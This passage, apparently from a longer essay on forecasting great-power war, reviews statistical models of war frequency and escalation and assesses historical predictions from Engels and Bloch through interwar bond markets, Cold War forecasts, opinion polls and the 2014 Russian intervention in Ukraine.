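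His comparison with the nineteenth century is shaky because, for years before 1920, the Correlates of War counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions from Britain and France. Its list for 1816 has 23 states, all but two of them European. Europe was unusually peaceful after Napoleon's defeat, so the early figures probably understate how violent the world was, which would hide a later decline. Clauset's data come from the same source and have the same weakness.

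Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Pinker does, because the result approximates one person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that the population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars stay the same size. He adds that it means assuming a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Pinker's measure is suited to judging how dangerous life is for the average person, but raw death counts are more useful for judging whether the forces that produce wars have changed.

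*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) uses an algorithm to find dates of change, rather than testing a date chosen in advance. The algorithm divides the sequence of wars wherever a division improves the fit to the death tolls enough to justify the added complexity. It places changes at around 1910 and 1950, both in absolute deaths and relative to population, as well as in the 1830s and 1994.

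This result counts against a strictly constant pattern. But the dates 1910 and 1950 fall on either side of the two world wars, so it could mean that those forty years were exceptionally violent and that the years since 1950 have been a return to normal. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) uses a simpler test of the risk of death in battle from 1816 to 2007, and finds no clear evidence of a decline and no sign of an increase.

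The risk of direct war between great powers has probably fallen, but the statistics can't show by how much. They are even less reassuring about how large such a war could be. Pinker himself accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive.

### How wars become large

A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to find out which matters most. It divides each year's deaths by the previous year's, so 2 means deaths doubled and 0.5 means they halved.

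Most of their data come from civil wars. In 44 percent of cases the number of deaths did not change from one year to the next, partly because some records spread a war's total evenly over its years. Otherwise deaths were about as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it. Each further year of fighting carried roughly a 10 percent chance that deaths would double and a 1 percent chance that they would grow at least tenfold.

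To simulate a civil war, the researchers drew a duration and a first-year death toll at random from real wars. They then multiplied each year's deaths by a randomly drawn escalation factor to get the next year's. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real ones. When they left out escalation and multiplied the first year's deaths by the duration, they got too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

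The data contain only 22 wars between states, too few to build a separate model, so the researchers adapted the civil-war model. They shortened the wars, multiplied the first year's deaths by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, applied two escalation factors a year. Because they tested several versions against the historical record, the good fit is weaker evidence than it is for civil wars.

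Very bloody civil wars tend to de-escalate, perhaps because rebel groups run short of people and resources. But Clauset and colleagues found that wars between states are as likely to escalate as to de-escalate, however large they already are.

If that is right, a war's final size is hard to predict from its first year. Suppose two wars each kill 5,000 soldiers in their first year and last three years. If the yearly toll stays the same in one, it kills 15,000 in total, but if the toll in the other grows tenfold in the second year and then holds, that war kills 105,000. For hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the model's forecasts fall between 1,000 and 1,000,000 battle deaths. A sound forecast of a war between states would need at least as wide a range, so leaders have no statistical grounds for expecting a short war with few deaths.

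The model may even underestimate the uncertainty for a great-power war, because the data include no all-out war between great powers and no use of nuclear weapons. Such weapons could kill millions on the first day, without year-to-year escalation.

### Extrapolating to human extinction

Braumoeller extended the power law to wars that kill everyone. According to 80,000 Hours, his model gives any new war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. With a war starting every two years, that comes to about 0.5 percent over 30 years and 1.5 percent over a century. Clauset's power law gives a war almost the same chance, about 1 in 3,000, of causing 8 billion battle deaths.

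The calculation treats every war as a draw from the same distribution, so it gives a border war between two small countries the same chance of ending humanity as a war between the United States and China. It also assumes that the power law still holds for wars nearly 500 times deadlier than the Second World War. Clare points out that other distributions also fit past wars well, and that under most of them such wars are much less likely.

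Even if the power law is correct, nobody knows its slope, α, precisely enough for this purpose. Clauset's estimate has a margin of 0.07 either way. Doubling that margin, which the data easily allow, gives a chance per war anywhere from about 1 in 430 to about 1 in 21,000.

Clare gives two reasons why the model could underestimate the risk. Many of the wars in the data were fought with cannons and horses, so they are a poor guide to what modern weapons could do. The data also leave out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, about 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction. Under the power law, though, halving the required battle deaths makes such a war only about 44 percent more likely.

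On balance, he thinks 1.5 percent per century is too high, because a conventional war on that scale would be extremely hard to organise and leaders would have strong incentives to stop before everyone was dead. But he thinks Braumoeller's work makes it hard to dismiss the possibility of such a war altogether.

### Clare's combined estimates

Clare's estimate of the chance of war gives some weight to both sides of the long-peace debate. He considers two possibilities, that the risk is still 2 percent a year or that it fell by 80 percent after 1945, to 0.4 percent. Setting aside how long the peace had lasted, he gave the first a 65 percent chance of being right and the second 35 percent.

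He then updated the weights to reflect the 77 years of peace up to 2022. A peace that long had a 21 percent chance if the risk of war was constant and a 73 percent chance if it had fallen. Multiplying each chance by its starting weight gives 0.14 for constant risk and 0.26 for lower risk. The weight on lower risk is its share of the total, so it rises from about 35 percent to about 65 percent.

Over the next 77 years, the chance of at least one war is 79 percent at the constant rate and 27 percent at the lower one. Weighting these figures by 35 and 65 percent gives about a 45 percent chance of war by the end of the century. Starting out 80 percent sure of constant risk would raise that to 55 percent, while starting out 40 percent sure would lower it to 35 percent. The lower rate rests on Clare's assumption that risk fell by 80 percent, which the data can't confirm.

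The same method gives about 22 percent by 2050, close to the 20 percent chance of a third world war by 2050 that Metaculus users gave in March 2023. Clare's own forecast of about 30 percent by 2050 is higher, as it should be, since it also covers much smaller wars. He has put the chance of a war with about twice the battle deaths of the Second World War at roughly 8 percent by 2100.

Clare puts the chance of an extinction-level war this century at between 0.025 and 1 percent. The upper end is a judgement, somewhat below the 1.5 percent from Braumoeller's model. For the lower end, he starts from an estimate by 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons have a 0.01 percent chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and guesses that half of this comes from escalation in a major war. He then assigns the same 0.005 percent to each of four other routes: biological weapons, AI,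 weapons not yet invented and conventional war. The five add up to 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000, but only the nuclear figure is based on an estimate specific to that route.

A war could also do permanent damage without killing everyone, for example by leaving a dictatorship in control of much of the world. Clare guesses that this risk is about as large as the risk of extinction, so adding the two doubles his estimate to between 0.05 and 2 percent.

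## What was predicted before the two world wars

Statistics can suggest how often great-power wars start and how large they become, but not what people could have foreseen just before one. Before each world war, people predicted both the outbreak of war and its severity, and many were right about one but wrong about the other.

The famous predictions are a biased sample. Writers still quote forecasts that were strikingly right, such as those of Friedrich Engels and Helmuth von Moltke, or strikingly wrong, such as H. N. Brailsford's, but hardly anyone remembers those that were dull or half right. The famous cases can show what kinds of mistake people made, but not how common each was. War plans, bond prices and official casualty estimates are better evidence of ordinary opinion because they reflect the judgement of many people with money or lives at stake.

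### Two early warnings of a long war

In December 1887, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels predicted in *Introduction to Borkheim* that the only war left for Germany to fight was a world war. Eight to ten million soldiers would strip Europe bare. The war would match the devastation of the Thirty Years' War in only three or four years and spread it over the whole continent, with famine, disease and the collapse of trade and credit. Crowns would roll in the gutter "by the dozen". He reasoned that the European states were in an arms race that could end only in war. Three weeks later, in *Engels to Friedrich Adolph Sorge*, he raised the number of combatants to between ten and fifteen million, wondered how anyone would feed them, and ruled out a quick victory.

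The First World War lasted a little over four years. Engels underestimated the size of the armies, since some 65 million men served, but he was right that crowns would fall. The emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their thrones, as did about twenty lesser German rulers. The only consequence he called absolutely certain was general exhaustion and the conditions for the victory of the working class. The exhaustion came, but the part about the working class was his least accurate prediction, since Russia was the only great power to have a lasting socialist revolution.

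Moltke, who had commanded the Prussian armies that beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, told the German parliament in May 1890 that the next war could last seven years or even thirty. *A Thirty Years' War?* (1993) quotes him explaining that, because the great powers were armed as never before, none could be beaten so thoroughly in one or two campaigns that it would accept harsh terms and be unable to fight again.

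The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*, written that week, also gives Moltke's reasons for thinking war likely. He believed governments had become more cautious, but he saw a new danger in the discontent of the masses and the ambitions of nationalities and races. The magazine called the speech by far the most appalling prediction yet made about the next war, and thought it destroyed a growing hope that wars between mass armies would be short. Moltke also had a reason to sound alarming, because he was supporting a bill to add 18,000 recruits a year to the army.

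Neither man gave a date, and war did not come until 1914, so it is hard to judge how well they forecast its onset. If the risk after Moltke's speech was 3 percent a year, the chance of 24 years of peace was about 48 percent, compared with about 8 percent if the risk was 10 percent a year. Anyone who took the speech to mean that war was imminent would have been wrong for more than two decades.

### Bloch on trenches and bankruptcy

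Ivan Bloch, a banker from Warsaw, spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The English edition of the last volume, *Is War Now Impossible?*, appeared in 1899 with a long interview by the journalist W. T. Stead. In the interview, Bloch says he is talking about a war between the alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy and the alliance of France and Russia, not about colonial expeditions or "frontier brawls". The war he describes is close to the one that broke out in 1914.

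He thought such a war had become impossible for three reasons. Modern weapons had made attack impracticable. Armies had grown so large, and economies so complex, that no society could support a long war. Any attempt to fight one would end in a catastrophe that destroyed "all existing political organisations". His meaning of "impossible" varied, sometimes that nobody could win and sometimes that nobody would try. He told Stead that weapons were becoming so deadly that men would soon stop fighting altogether, but also that there would be terrible bloodshed until they had learned from experience how deadly the weapons were.

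Bloch's military argument was that modern rifles would keep armies apart. A soldier firing from a trench could kill at long range while offering the enemy very little to aim at, but attackers had to cross open ground. Bloch doubted that opposing soldiers would ever get within a hundred yards of each other. He considered the bayonet obsolete, pointing out that cold steel had caused only 1 percent of German deaths in the war of 1870. Russia's General Dragomirov, a great believer in the bayonet, strongly disagreed.

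*A True Forecast*, a November 1918 newspaper article, quotes Bloch's prediction of how a war would unfold. At first the slaughter would be so great that commanders could not get their troops to fight a battle to a decisive result. Then the war would become a stalemate in which neither army could get at the other, and the strain on both sides' resources would keep growing.

Bloch's prediction describes the Western Front from the autumn of 1914 well. *The Great War* (2016) says that the spade was as important as the gun, and that smokeless powder left soldiers visible to the enemy all the time, while camouflaged artillery was almost invisible. *Science and the Great War*, written during the fighting, said that much of what Bloch had predicted had already come true, and raised the question of whether the rest would too.

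Some of Bloch's other predictions were wrong. He expected generals to give up attacking permanently once they had learned from experience, but British and French commanders were still trying to break through in 1917. He also expected "the bankruptcy of nations", assuming that states would either keep to peacetime financial rules or collapse. Instead, governments changed the rules in 1914 and kept paying for the war. In *Earning from History?*, the historian Ferguson (2008) describes what they did in the first weeks. Russia and others stopped exchanging their currencies for gold. Britain and the United States issued emergency paper money. The British government postponed the payment of debts and promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on bills it bought from the banks.

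Bloch also underestimated how long people would put up with the strain of war. In the last days of July 1914, about 750,000 members and supporters of Germany's Social Democratic Party joined protests against war, but within weeks many socialist politicians and union leaders across Europe were supporting the war effort. Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany eventually broke down, much as Bloch had said, but only after three or four years of fighting, and Britain and France never did.

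### What Angell and Brailsford claimed

In the preface he added to *The Great Illusion* (1909) in October 1913, Norman Angell wrote that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", even for the winner. People often misremember him as having said, shortly before 1914, that trade had made war impossible.

Angell argued that wealth in an industrial society depends on credit and contracts. A conqueror who seized property would destroy the confidence on which credit depends, and because finance is international, the damage would spread to the conqueror's own economy. A conqueror who left property alone would gain nothing, because the wealth would stay with its owners. When Germany annexed Alsace, for example, no individual German received any Alsatian's property. Angell compared conquest to multiplying a number by x and then dividing it by x, which leaves the original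 number.

He also tried to show that military power does not make a country richer. Belgium's 3 percent bonds sold for 96 and Germany's for 82, so investors trusted a small state more than a great power. This was his weakest evidence, since Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914.

Ferguson, among others, writes that Angell thought a war between the great powers had become an economic impossibility because of "the delicate interdependence of international finance". Angell uses that phrase in a chapter summary, but there he is calling the confiscation of an enemy's property an economic impossibility. World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* notes that this misreading is common, and describes his actual view as that war was irrational and that common but naive beliefs about power drove countries into it. Angell hoped that if enough people gave up those beliefs, the motive for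 aggression would fade. The outbreak of war didn't refute this conditional forecast, because most people had not given them up. The cost of the war to the winners supports his economic case. By 1920 an investor who had held British government bonds since 1913 had lost 46 percent in real terms.

Brailsford, a British journalist and socialist, did make a forecast that war could refute. He had served on an international commission that investigated atrocities in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. In 1914 he declared that the age of conquest in Europe was over and that its national frontiers were final, except in the Balkans and perhaps on the fringes of the Austrian and Russian empires. "My own belief", he wrote, "is that there will be no more wars among the six great powers." The war began in the region he had excepted, but he had not foreseen that a war there could draw in the rest of the continent.

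Others shared his view. The commission's chairman wrote in his introduction to its report, published that spring, that the great powers had discovered that the richest country has the most to lose by war, and that each of them wanted peace above all. In July the British cabinet was more worried about civil war in Ireland than about war in Europe. Even in Vienna and Belgrade, many who expected war thought it would be local.

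### Short plans and private fears

The general staffs, the officers who prepared each country's war plans, all planned for a rapid war that one or two great battles would decide. This seems at first to contradict Engels, Moltke and Bloch. From the 1970s, historians explained these plans by a "short-war illusion", which supposedly made leaders more willing to risk war.

1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025), an encyclopedia article by the historian David Morgan-Owen, argues that it is a myth that military leaders expected a short war. German officers had thought for three decades about how to fight several great powers at once, and believed a long war was possible and perhaps likely. They planned for a quick victory because they expected to lose a long war, in which their enemies' larger populations and economies would count for more. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who commanded the German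 army in 1914, chose not to invade the Netherlands, partly so that Germany could still import goods through it if the war was long. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, intended his first attacks to tie down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, not to win the war.

Britain's behaviour fits this view too. Lord Kitchener, who became war minister in August 1914, said the war would last at least three years, and the government began raising armies that could not be ready before 1915. In mid-August the navy ordered destroyers and submarines, assuming they would still be useful a year later. But these decisions came after the war began, so they are weaker evidence of what British leaders had believed in June. Some French and Russian planners were much more hopeful, and thought the war would be over in four months if Britain joined and cut off Germany's overseas trade.

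A war plan is therefore a poor guide to what the planners expect. A general staff that sees only a 30 percent chance of a short war should still plan for one if it is sure to lose a long war. The revised account makes the decisions of 1914 harder to explain, because it means leaders chose war knowing how bad it might be. 1914-1918-online suggests several reasons, including fear of looking weak and, among German officers, of losing social standing. Civilian politicians made the final decision in Germany, France and Britain, and few of them expected an easy victory.

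### What bond prices showed before July 1914

Investors in government bonds lose money if they fail to foresee a war, so bond prices are a record of what well-informed people expected. A bond's yield, its yearly interest divided by its price, rises when investors sell and the price falls. Ferguson collected yields for the weeks around 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne.

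| Yield on government bonds (percent) | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

Nearly three weeks after the assassination, investors were paying slightly more for British bonds than before it. Only Austrian bonds had fallen much, as one would expect if investors foresaw a war between Austria and Serbia but not a general one. The London Times mentioned the financial dangers of the crisis on page 19 on 22 July, and Ferguson found no earlier mention in the English-language press. In the last week of the month, the price of British bonds fell by about 6 percent. By 31 July the stock exchanges of continental Europe, London and New York had all closed, and London's did not reopen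 until January.

Ferguson concludes that the First World War came as a surprise, and that historians who trace its causes back for decades make it look far more likely than it seemed at the time. People knew a great war was possible, since novels about German invasions sold well, but he thinks they had no way to assign it a probability.

*Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005) quotes The Economist as thinking it obvious that a major war would force governments to borrow heavily and so drive up interest rates. If investors agreed, bond prices must have stayed so steady because investors thought such a war unlikely or didn't think about it at all, not because they expected it to do little damage.

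The prices are much harder to convert into a probability of war, because they combine the chance of war with the loss investors expected from it. British bonds lost 9.3 percent by the end of 1914. If investors had expected a loss of that size, the 1.2 percent drop in price between 17 and 24 July would mean they had raised their estimate of the chance of war by about 13 percentage points. If they had expected to lose 30 percent, the same drop would mean a rise of only 4 points. A risk that investors had believed in for years would not show up in these weekly changes, because the price would already allow for it.

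Two economists who commented on Ferguson's paper raised other difficulties. They were mainly discussing why markets stayed calm after the terrorist attacks of 2001, but their points also apply to 1914. Other forces can hide the effect of a rising risk of war on markets, and Ferguson himself says that money was plentiful in the years before 1914. Lenders who worry about a disaster may also ignore the risk, because otherwise they would lose business to lenders who don't worry. Hélène Rey, one of the two economists, objected that Ferguson had only four episodes (the two world wars, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis) and that investors behaved differently in each.

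Ferguson also goes too far in writing that the war "was not a high-probability event; otherwise more contemporaries would have seen it coming". Investors' surprise shows that they thought war unlikely, but they could have been wrong. They had watched crises over Morocco and the Balkans pass without a general war, and may therefore have expected the next one to pass too.

### Expecting war in the 1930s

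The Second World War surprised far fewer people than the first. *The Next War*, written two years after the armistice of 1918, reports that the phrase "the next war" already appeared many times a day in the right-wing newspapers of Berlin, Vienna, Budapest and Paris. Those who used the phrase were right that another war would come, but it began almost twenty years later.

Investors in London seem to have begun preparing for war well before 1939. Ferguson finds that they sold German bonds almost from the day Hitler took office in January 1933, and French bonds from 1935. Polish bond prices became more volatile in the spring of 1936, and Czech bond prices in the spring of 1938. Shares in Vickers, Britain's largest arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. From February 1938 the pound slipped against the dollar and the Bank of England lost gold and dollars, which suggests that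 people were moving money out of London.

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to go to war over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and Britain and France agreed at Munich to let him take it. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, came home speaking of "peace for our time". Markets recovered only briefly. The Economist wrote that week that nearly everyone in the City, London's financial district, had seen a strong possibility of a war involving Britain. Ferguson suggests that investors had allowed for war in their prices at least a year before it began, and perhaps three years before.

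The earlier dates are doubtful. In the 1930s many governments defaulted on their debts or stopped money from leaving the country, so investors had reason to sell German bonds even if they expected peace. France also devalued its currency in 1936. And foreigners' net holdings in the United States fell by about $600 million between 1936 and 1938, when Europeans who feared war should have been adding to them. The evidence from 1938 is stronger, because several markets moved together and The Economist gave the same explanation at the time.

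Official opinion was more divided. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, said in January 1939 that he did not believe war was likely that year. Yet in the autumn of 1936 he had secretly told his staff to plan for one, as a precaution against "an emergency never likely to happen". The British public was more sceptical than Chamberlain. In a poll after Munich, more than four in five people did not believe Hitler's assurance that he had no further territorial ambitions in Europe. This did not necessarily mean that they expected war, and many people still hoped Britain could stay out of one.

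### The bombing forecasts

Much of the dread in Britain was about air raids. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 government planners estimated that a German air offensive lasting sixty days would kill 600,000 people in Britain and injure 1.2 million. Richard Titmuss later described the official reasoning in *Problems of Social Policy*, his history of Britain's wartime social services. The planners multiplied three numbers:

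600 tons of bombs a day × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1.8 million casualties

The planners assumed that a third of the casualties would die, or about 17 people per ton. They based the figure of 50 casualties per ton on the German air raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which were unusually deadly. Two of these raids, in daylight, had caught crowds in the open with little warning and caused more than 100 casualties per ton. In all German air raids on Britain in the First World War, about 300 tons of bombs killed some 1,400 people and injured 3,400, or 16 casualties per ton.

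German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War, a tenth of what the planners had expected in two months. Germany dropped or launched more than 70,000 tons on Britain over the whole war, about twice the 36,000 tons in the forecast. But the planners had overestimated the deaths per ton, which averaged less than one instead of 17.

Precautions explain part of the difference. The forecasts encouraged the government to provide shelters and to evacuate about one and a half million people from the cities in September 1939, which may have prevented some of the predicted deaths. But precautions can hardly explain a twentyfold error. German crews mostly bombed at night and often missed, and many bombs fell on empty ground or on buildings whose occupants had taken shelter. The Allies dropped over a million tons of bombs on Germany, far more than fell on Britain,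 and also killed less than one person per ton.

The war as a whole was probably much worse than most people expected, although few of them gave a figure. After Munich the Financial Times expressed gratitude at having escaped a war "more intense and destructive even than that of 1914-18". Ferguson estimates that the Second World War killed about five times as many people as the First. Most of them died in Eastern Europe and China, from combat, hunger, disease or murder by German and Japanese forces. The planners' calculation included none of these causes. It covered only British air-raid deaths, which they greatly overestimated, and even an accurate figure would have been almost no help in predicting the total.

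### Right about one question, wrong about the other

The table sorts the predictions by what they implied about onset and severity.

| Who | Would the great powers fight? | How bad would it be? |
|---|---|---|
| Engels, 1887 | Yes, with no date. Right | Three to four years of ruin. Largely right |
| Moltke, 1890 | Probably, with no date. Right | Possibly seven to thirty years. Right that it would be long |
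| Bloch, 1899 | No. Wrong | Stalemate and collapse. Largely right |
| Angell, 1909 | No forecast | Costly even for the winner. Right |
| Brailsford, 1914 | No. Wrong | No forecast |
| General staffs before 1914 | Prepared for it | Planned a short war, but often feared a long one |
| London investors, early July 1914 | Apparently not. Wrong | Very damaging to markets. Right |
| British air planners, 1937 | Assumed it for planning | 600,000 British deaths from bombing. Ten times too many |
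| London investors, 1938 | Quite likely. Right | Worse for British shares than for American ones. Wrong |

The investors of 1938 were wrong because they relied on the First World War, in which American shares had done much better than British ones. From 1939 to 1948, British shares were on average 50 percent above their 1938 level in real terms, and American shares only 25 percent. The air planners also relied on that war, and based their figure on its worst raids.

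Bloch made a different mistake. He estimated well how destructive a war would be, but he was wrong about whether one would start, because he assumed that governments would see that it would ruin everyone and keep out of it. In July 1914, however, several governments feared that backing down would also be disastrous, and some still hoped to win quickly or keep the war local.

Of those who correctly predicted that war would break out, only the investors of 1938 had much idea when it would. Engels and Moltke warned of a great-power war more than twenty years before it came in 1914, and anyone watching the London bond market that year had about a week's warning.

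## What was predicted after 1945

Predictions of a third world war began before the second was over. In April 1945 Stalin said his country would recover in fifteen or twenty years, "and then we'll have another go at it". The same year Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Both quotations come from the appendix to Mueller's *Quiet Cataclysm* (1995), which collects predictions about war and peace from several centuries.

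Mueller, who was arguing that war between developed countries was becoming obsolete, picked mostly predictions of catastrophe, so his collection can't show how many experts expected a world war. It is more useful for showing how they worded their predictions, because the wording often makes it impossible to say whether a prediction failed.

### Forecasts and "unless" warnings

Some of these people said that a catastrophe would come, and others that it would come unless governments changed course. Few gave a deadline.

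| Who | What would happen | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew, 1945 | War with the Soviet Union | None | None |
| Arnold Toynbee, historian, 1950 | A worse war than that of 1939–45 | None | None |
| Albert Einstein, 1950 | "We are doomed" | Unless mutual fear of attack ends soon | None |
| Winston Churchill, 1955 | No major war, most probably | None | Three or four years |
| C. P. Snow, 1960 | Some nuclear bombs go off | Unless states restrict nuclear weapons | Ten years |
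| Herman Kahn, nuclear strategist, 1961 | A cataclysm | Unless people think harder about strategy | 2000, perhaps even 1965 |
| Hans Morgenthau, 1979 | A nuclear world war | None | None |

Grew gave no date for his prediction, but it was proved wrong when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having fought the United States. Toynbee's could still come true, and only permanent peace could refute it.

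An "unless" warning is a forecast only of what will happen if nobody heeds it. It would be refuted only if governments ignored it and the deadline passed without a catastrophe. Kahn gave dates, but they don't help much, because nobody can say whether people had thought about strategy seriously enough by 2000.

Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, came closer to a testable claim. He said that the world must either accept limits on nuclear weapons or face "not a risk but a certainty". Without an agreement on testing, he predicted, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

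China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years, but nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 1960s, or has since. Snow's defenders could say that governments partly took his advice, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground. But the two superpowers had far more warheads in 1970 than in 1960, so the arms race he feared did happen. If his condition held, he gave zero probability to what happened, which earns an infinite penalty under the log score.

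Morgenthau, one of the founders of the academic study of international relations, made the bleakest of these predictions. He thought the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller took the quotation from a book by Morgenthau's former student Francis Boyle, who describes the occasion in *2011 Prospects for Humanity*. It was a private conversation at Morgenthau's home in Manhattan on 10 November 1979, when Morgenthau was 75 and had a serious heart condition. He said that, fortunately, he did not expect to live to see the war, and added, "But I am afraid you might." Boyle was 29, and his lifetime is the closest the prediction comes to a deadline. People quote the remark as an expert forecast, but Morgenthau made it in answer to a friend's question, and Boyle's account is the only record of it.

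Claims that nuclear war was bound to happen were common enough for the historian Paul Schroeder to write a reply. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply to History?*, he challenged the claim that anything that can go wrong eventually will. He asked why, in that case, it hadn't, and suggested that general war was less of a danger than humanity's violent past would lead us to expect.

The argument from Murphy's law is right that war will come eventually if the annual risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. But at 1 percent a year, the cumulative probability takes 69 years to reach one half, and at 0.1 percent it takes almost 700. The claim that war is inevitable is consistent with either level of risk.

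Churchill made a forecast with a clear deadline, and it turned out to be right. *Living with the Bomb* reported at the time that in March 1955 he told the House of Commons a major war was "most unlikely" for three or four years, because until then only the United States could deliver a full-scale hydrogen bomb attack at a few hours' notice. His argument is good, but the outcome is weak evidence for it, because even at the historical rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of four years without a great-power war is 92 percent.

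Many experts who didn't predict a war expected the Cold War to last a very long time. In 1986 Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, called it "a historical rivalry that will long endure". In 1988 the Soviet specialists Seweryn Bialer and Michael Mandelbaum expected the Soviet Union to remain America's main rival "far into the twenty-first century", but it dissolved in 1991. Mueller points out that governments settled the disputes over Eastern Europe and the division of Germany in a few months in 1989 and 1990 with very little violence, though many people had feared that only a war could settle them.

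The American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan did much better. In 1980 he wrote that the break-up of the Soviet empire might well be the defining event of the decade, though he thought it could also be the defining danger.

### What the public expected

Polls are a less selective record than a collection of quotations. As the war in Europe was ending in 1945, TIME reported that 36 percent of Americans expected their country to be in another war within 25 years, while 20 percent thought the Second World War would be the last. A year later, Gallup found that 65 percent expected a war within 25 years, according to Old Magazine Articles, a website that collects old journalism. Those who expected a war were right, because American troops were fighting in Korea by 1950. But the pollsters asked about any war, so the answers don't show how many people expected another world war.

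Later polls did ask about a world war. A 1977 survey described by AMSR, a British archive of market research, found that 37 percent of American voters saw at least an even chance of one within ten years, compared with 20 percent of people in what is now the European Union. This poll is unusually informative because a yes meant a probability of at least 50 percent. In April 1982 Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans thought their country was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, while 45 percent thought it unlikely. By 1991 only 28 percent thought it likely.

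The longest series comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the mid-1970s whether they expect the United States to fight in another world war within ten years. Demo Memo's *Will the U.S. Go to War?* (2019) reports some of the results.

| Year | Share of Americans expecting a world war within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 29–32% (the lowest) |
| 2000 | 38% |
| 2002 | 68% (the highest) |
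| 2018 | 50% |

Even as the Berlin Wall came down, nearly a third of Americans expected a world war. The jump after 2000 followed the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which did little to make war between great powers more likely. Some respondents may have counted the American campaign against terrorism as a world war. Either way, the share seems to follow the news more closely than the risk of great-power war. In 2018, 55 percent of people without a college degree expected a world war, compared with 40 percent of graduates.

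No world war in the strict sense broke out in the ten years after any of the polls up to 2002. Some later polls cover periods that have not yet ended. In Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), 58 percent of Americans, and 68 percent of young adults, said a world war would definitely or probably happen by 2050.

### Predictions made as the Cold War ended

In August 1990, when many people hoped for a lasting peace in Europe, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* that the next 45 years there would probably be less violent than the 45 years before the Cold War, but "substantially more violent than the past forty-five years". The forecast period ends in 2035, and Mearsheimer gave figures to check the prediction against. By his count, wars killed some 50 million Europeans between 1900 and 1945, but only about 15,000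 from 1945 to 1990, nearly all of them in Hungary in 1956 and Cyprus in 1974.

He has already been right about the lower limit. The wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s killed more than 100,000 people, and the war in Ukraine has killed far more than 15,000. But the forecast was not very precise, since any total from several times 15,000 to a little below 50 million would fit it.

Mearsheimer argued that peace had depended on there being two dominant powers instead of several, on rough equality between those two, and on nuclear weapons. Two powers form only one pair that could go to war, while the four or five powers he expected in the new Europe would form six or ten pairs. Having more powers also makes it easier for two to gang up on a third or for a strong state to bully a weak one, and harder to tell who will fight on which side. He admitted that no study had conclusively shown that a world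 of several powers is more dangerous, so he relied mainly on deduction.

He got some details right. He called civil war in Yugoslavia "a distinct possibility" and named Kosovo as a place where fighting might start. But he thought NATO would dissolve if the Cold War was really over, American troops would go home, and Germany would eventually want nuclear weapons. NATO has instead doubled its membership, American troops are still in Europe, and Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own.

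This makes it hard to say whether the forecast came true for the reasons he gave. The longer journal version, *Back to the Future* (1990), is more cautious. In a passage quoted by the blog To Prove Nothing (2008), Mearsheimer writes that the danger grows "if the Cold War ends and this scenario unfolds", and much of the scenario did not unfold. Some events do fit his forecast. The wars broke out in countries that no superpower was protecting, and Russia's attack on a weaker Ukraine is the kind of bullying he described. But the powers he expected to become dangerous rivals, such as Germany, France and Britain, are still allies.

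George Friedman and Meredith LeBard did worse with *The Coming War with Japan* (1991). They argued that without a common Soviet enemy, the United States and Japan would become rivals over trade and sea routes and fight a second war. Thirty-five years later the two countries are still allies. Both books predicted that allies would become rivals once the Soviet threat was gone, and gave too little weight to the possibility that the alliances would outlast their original purpose.

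Before an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in the Gulf War of 1991, many published forecasts put American deaths in the thousands, and some put them as high as 10,000. About 150 Americans died in battle. Like the British air planners of 1937, these forecasters overestimated the war's severity by expecting far too many deaths on their own side. In 2022, experts made the opposite mistake about Ukraine and expected a much shorter war than the one that followed.

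### Whether Russia would invade Ukraine

Most scholars did not predict Russia's first intervention in Ukraine. From 24 to 27 February 2014, the Teaching, Research, and International Policy project at the College of William & Mary asked 905 international relations scholars whether Russian forces would intervene in the country's political crisis. Only 14 percent said yes, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?*. On 28 February Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea.

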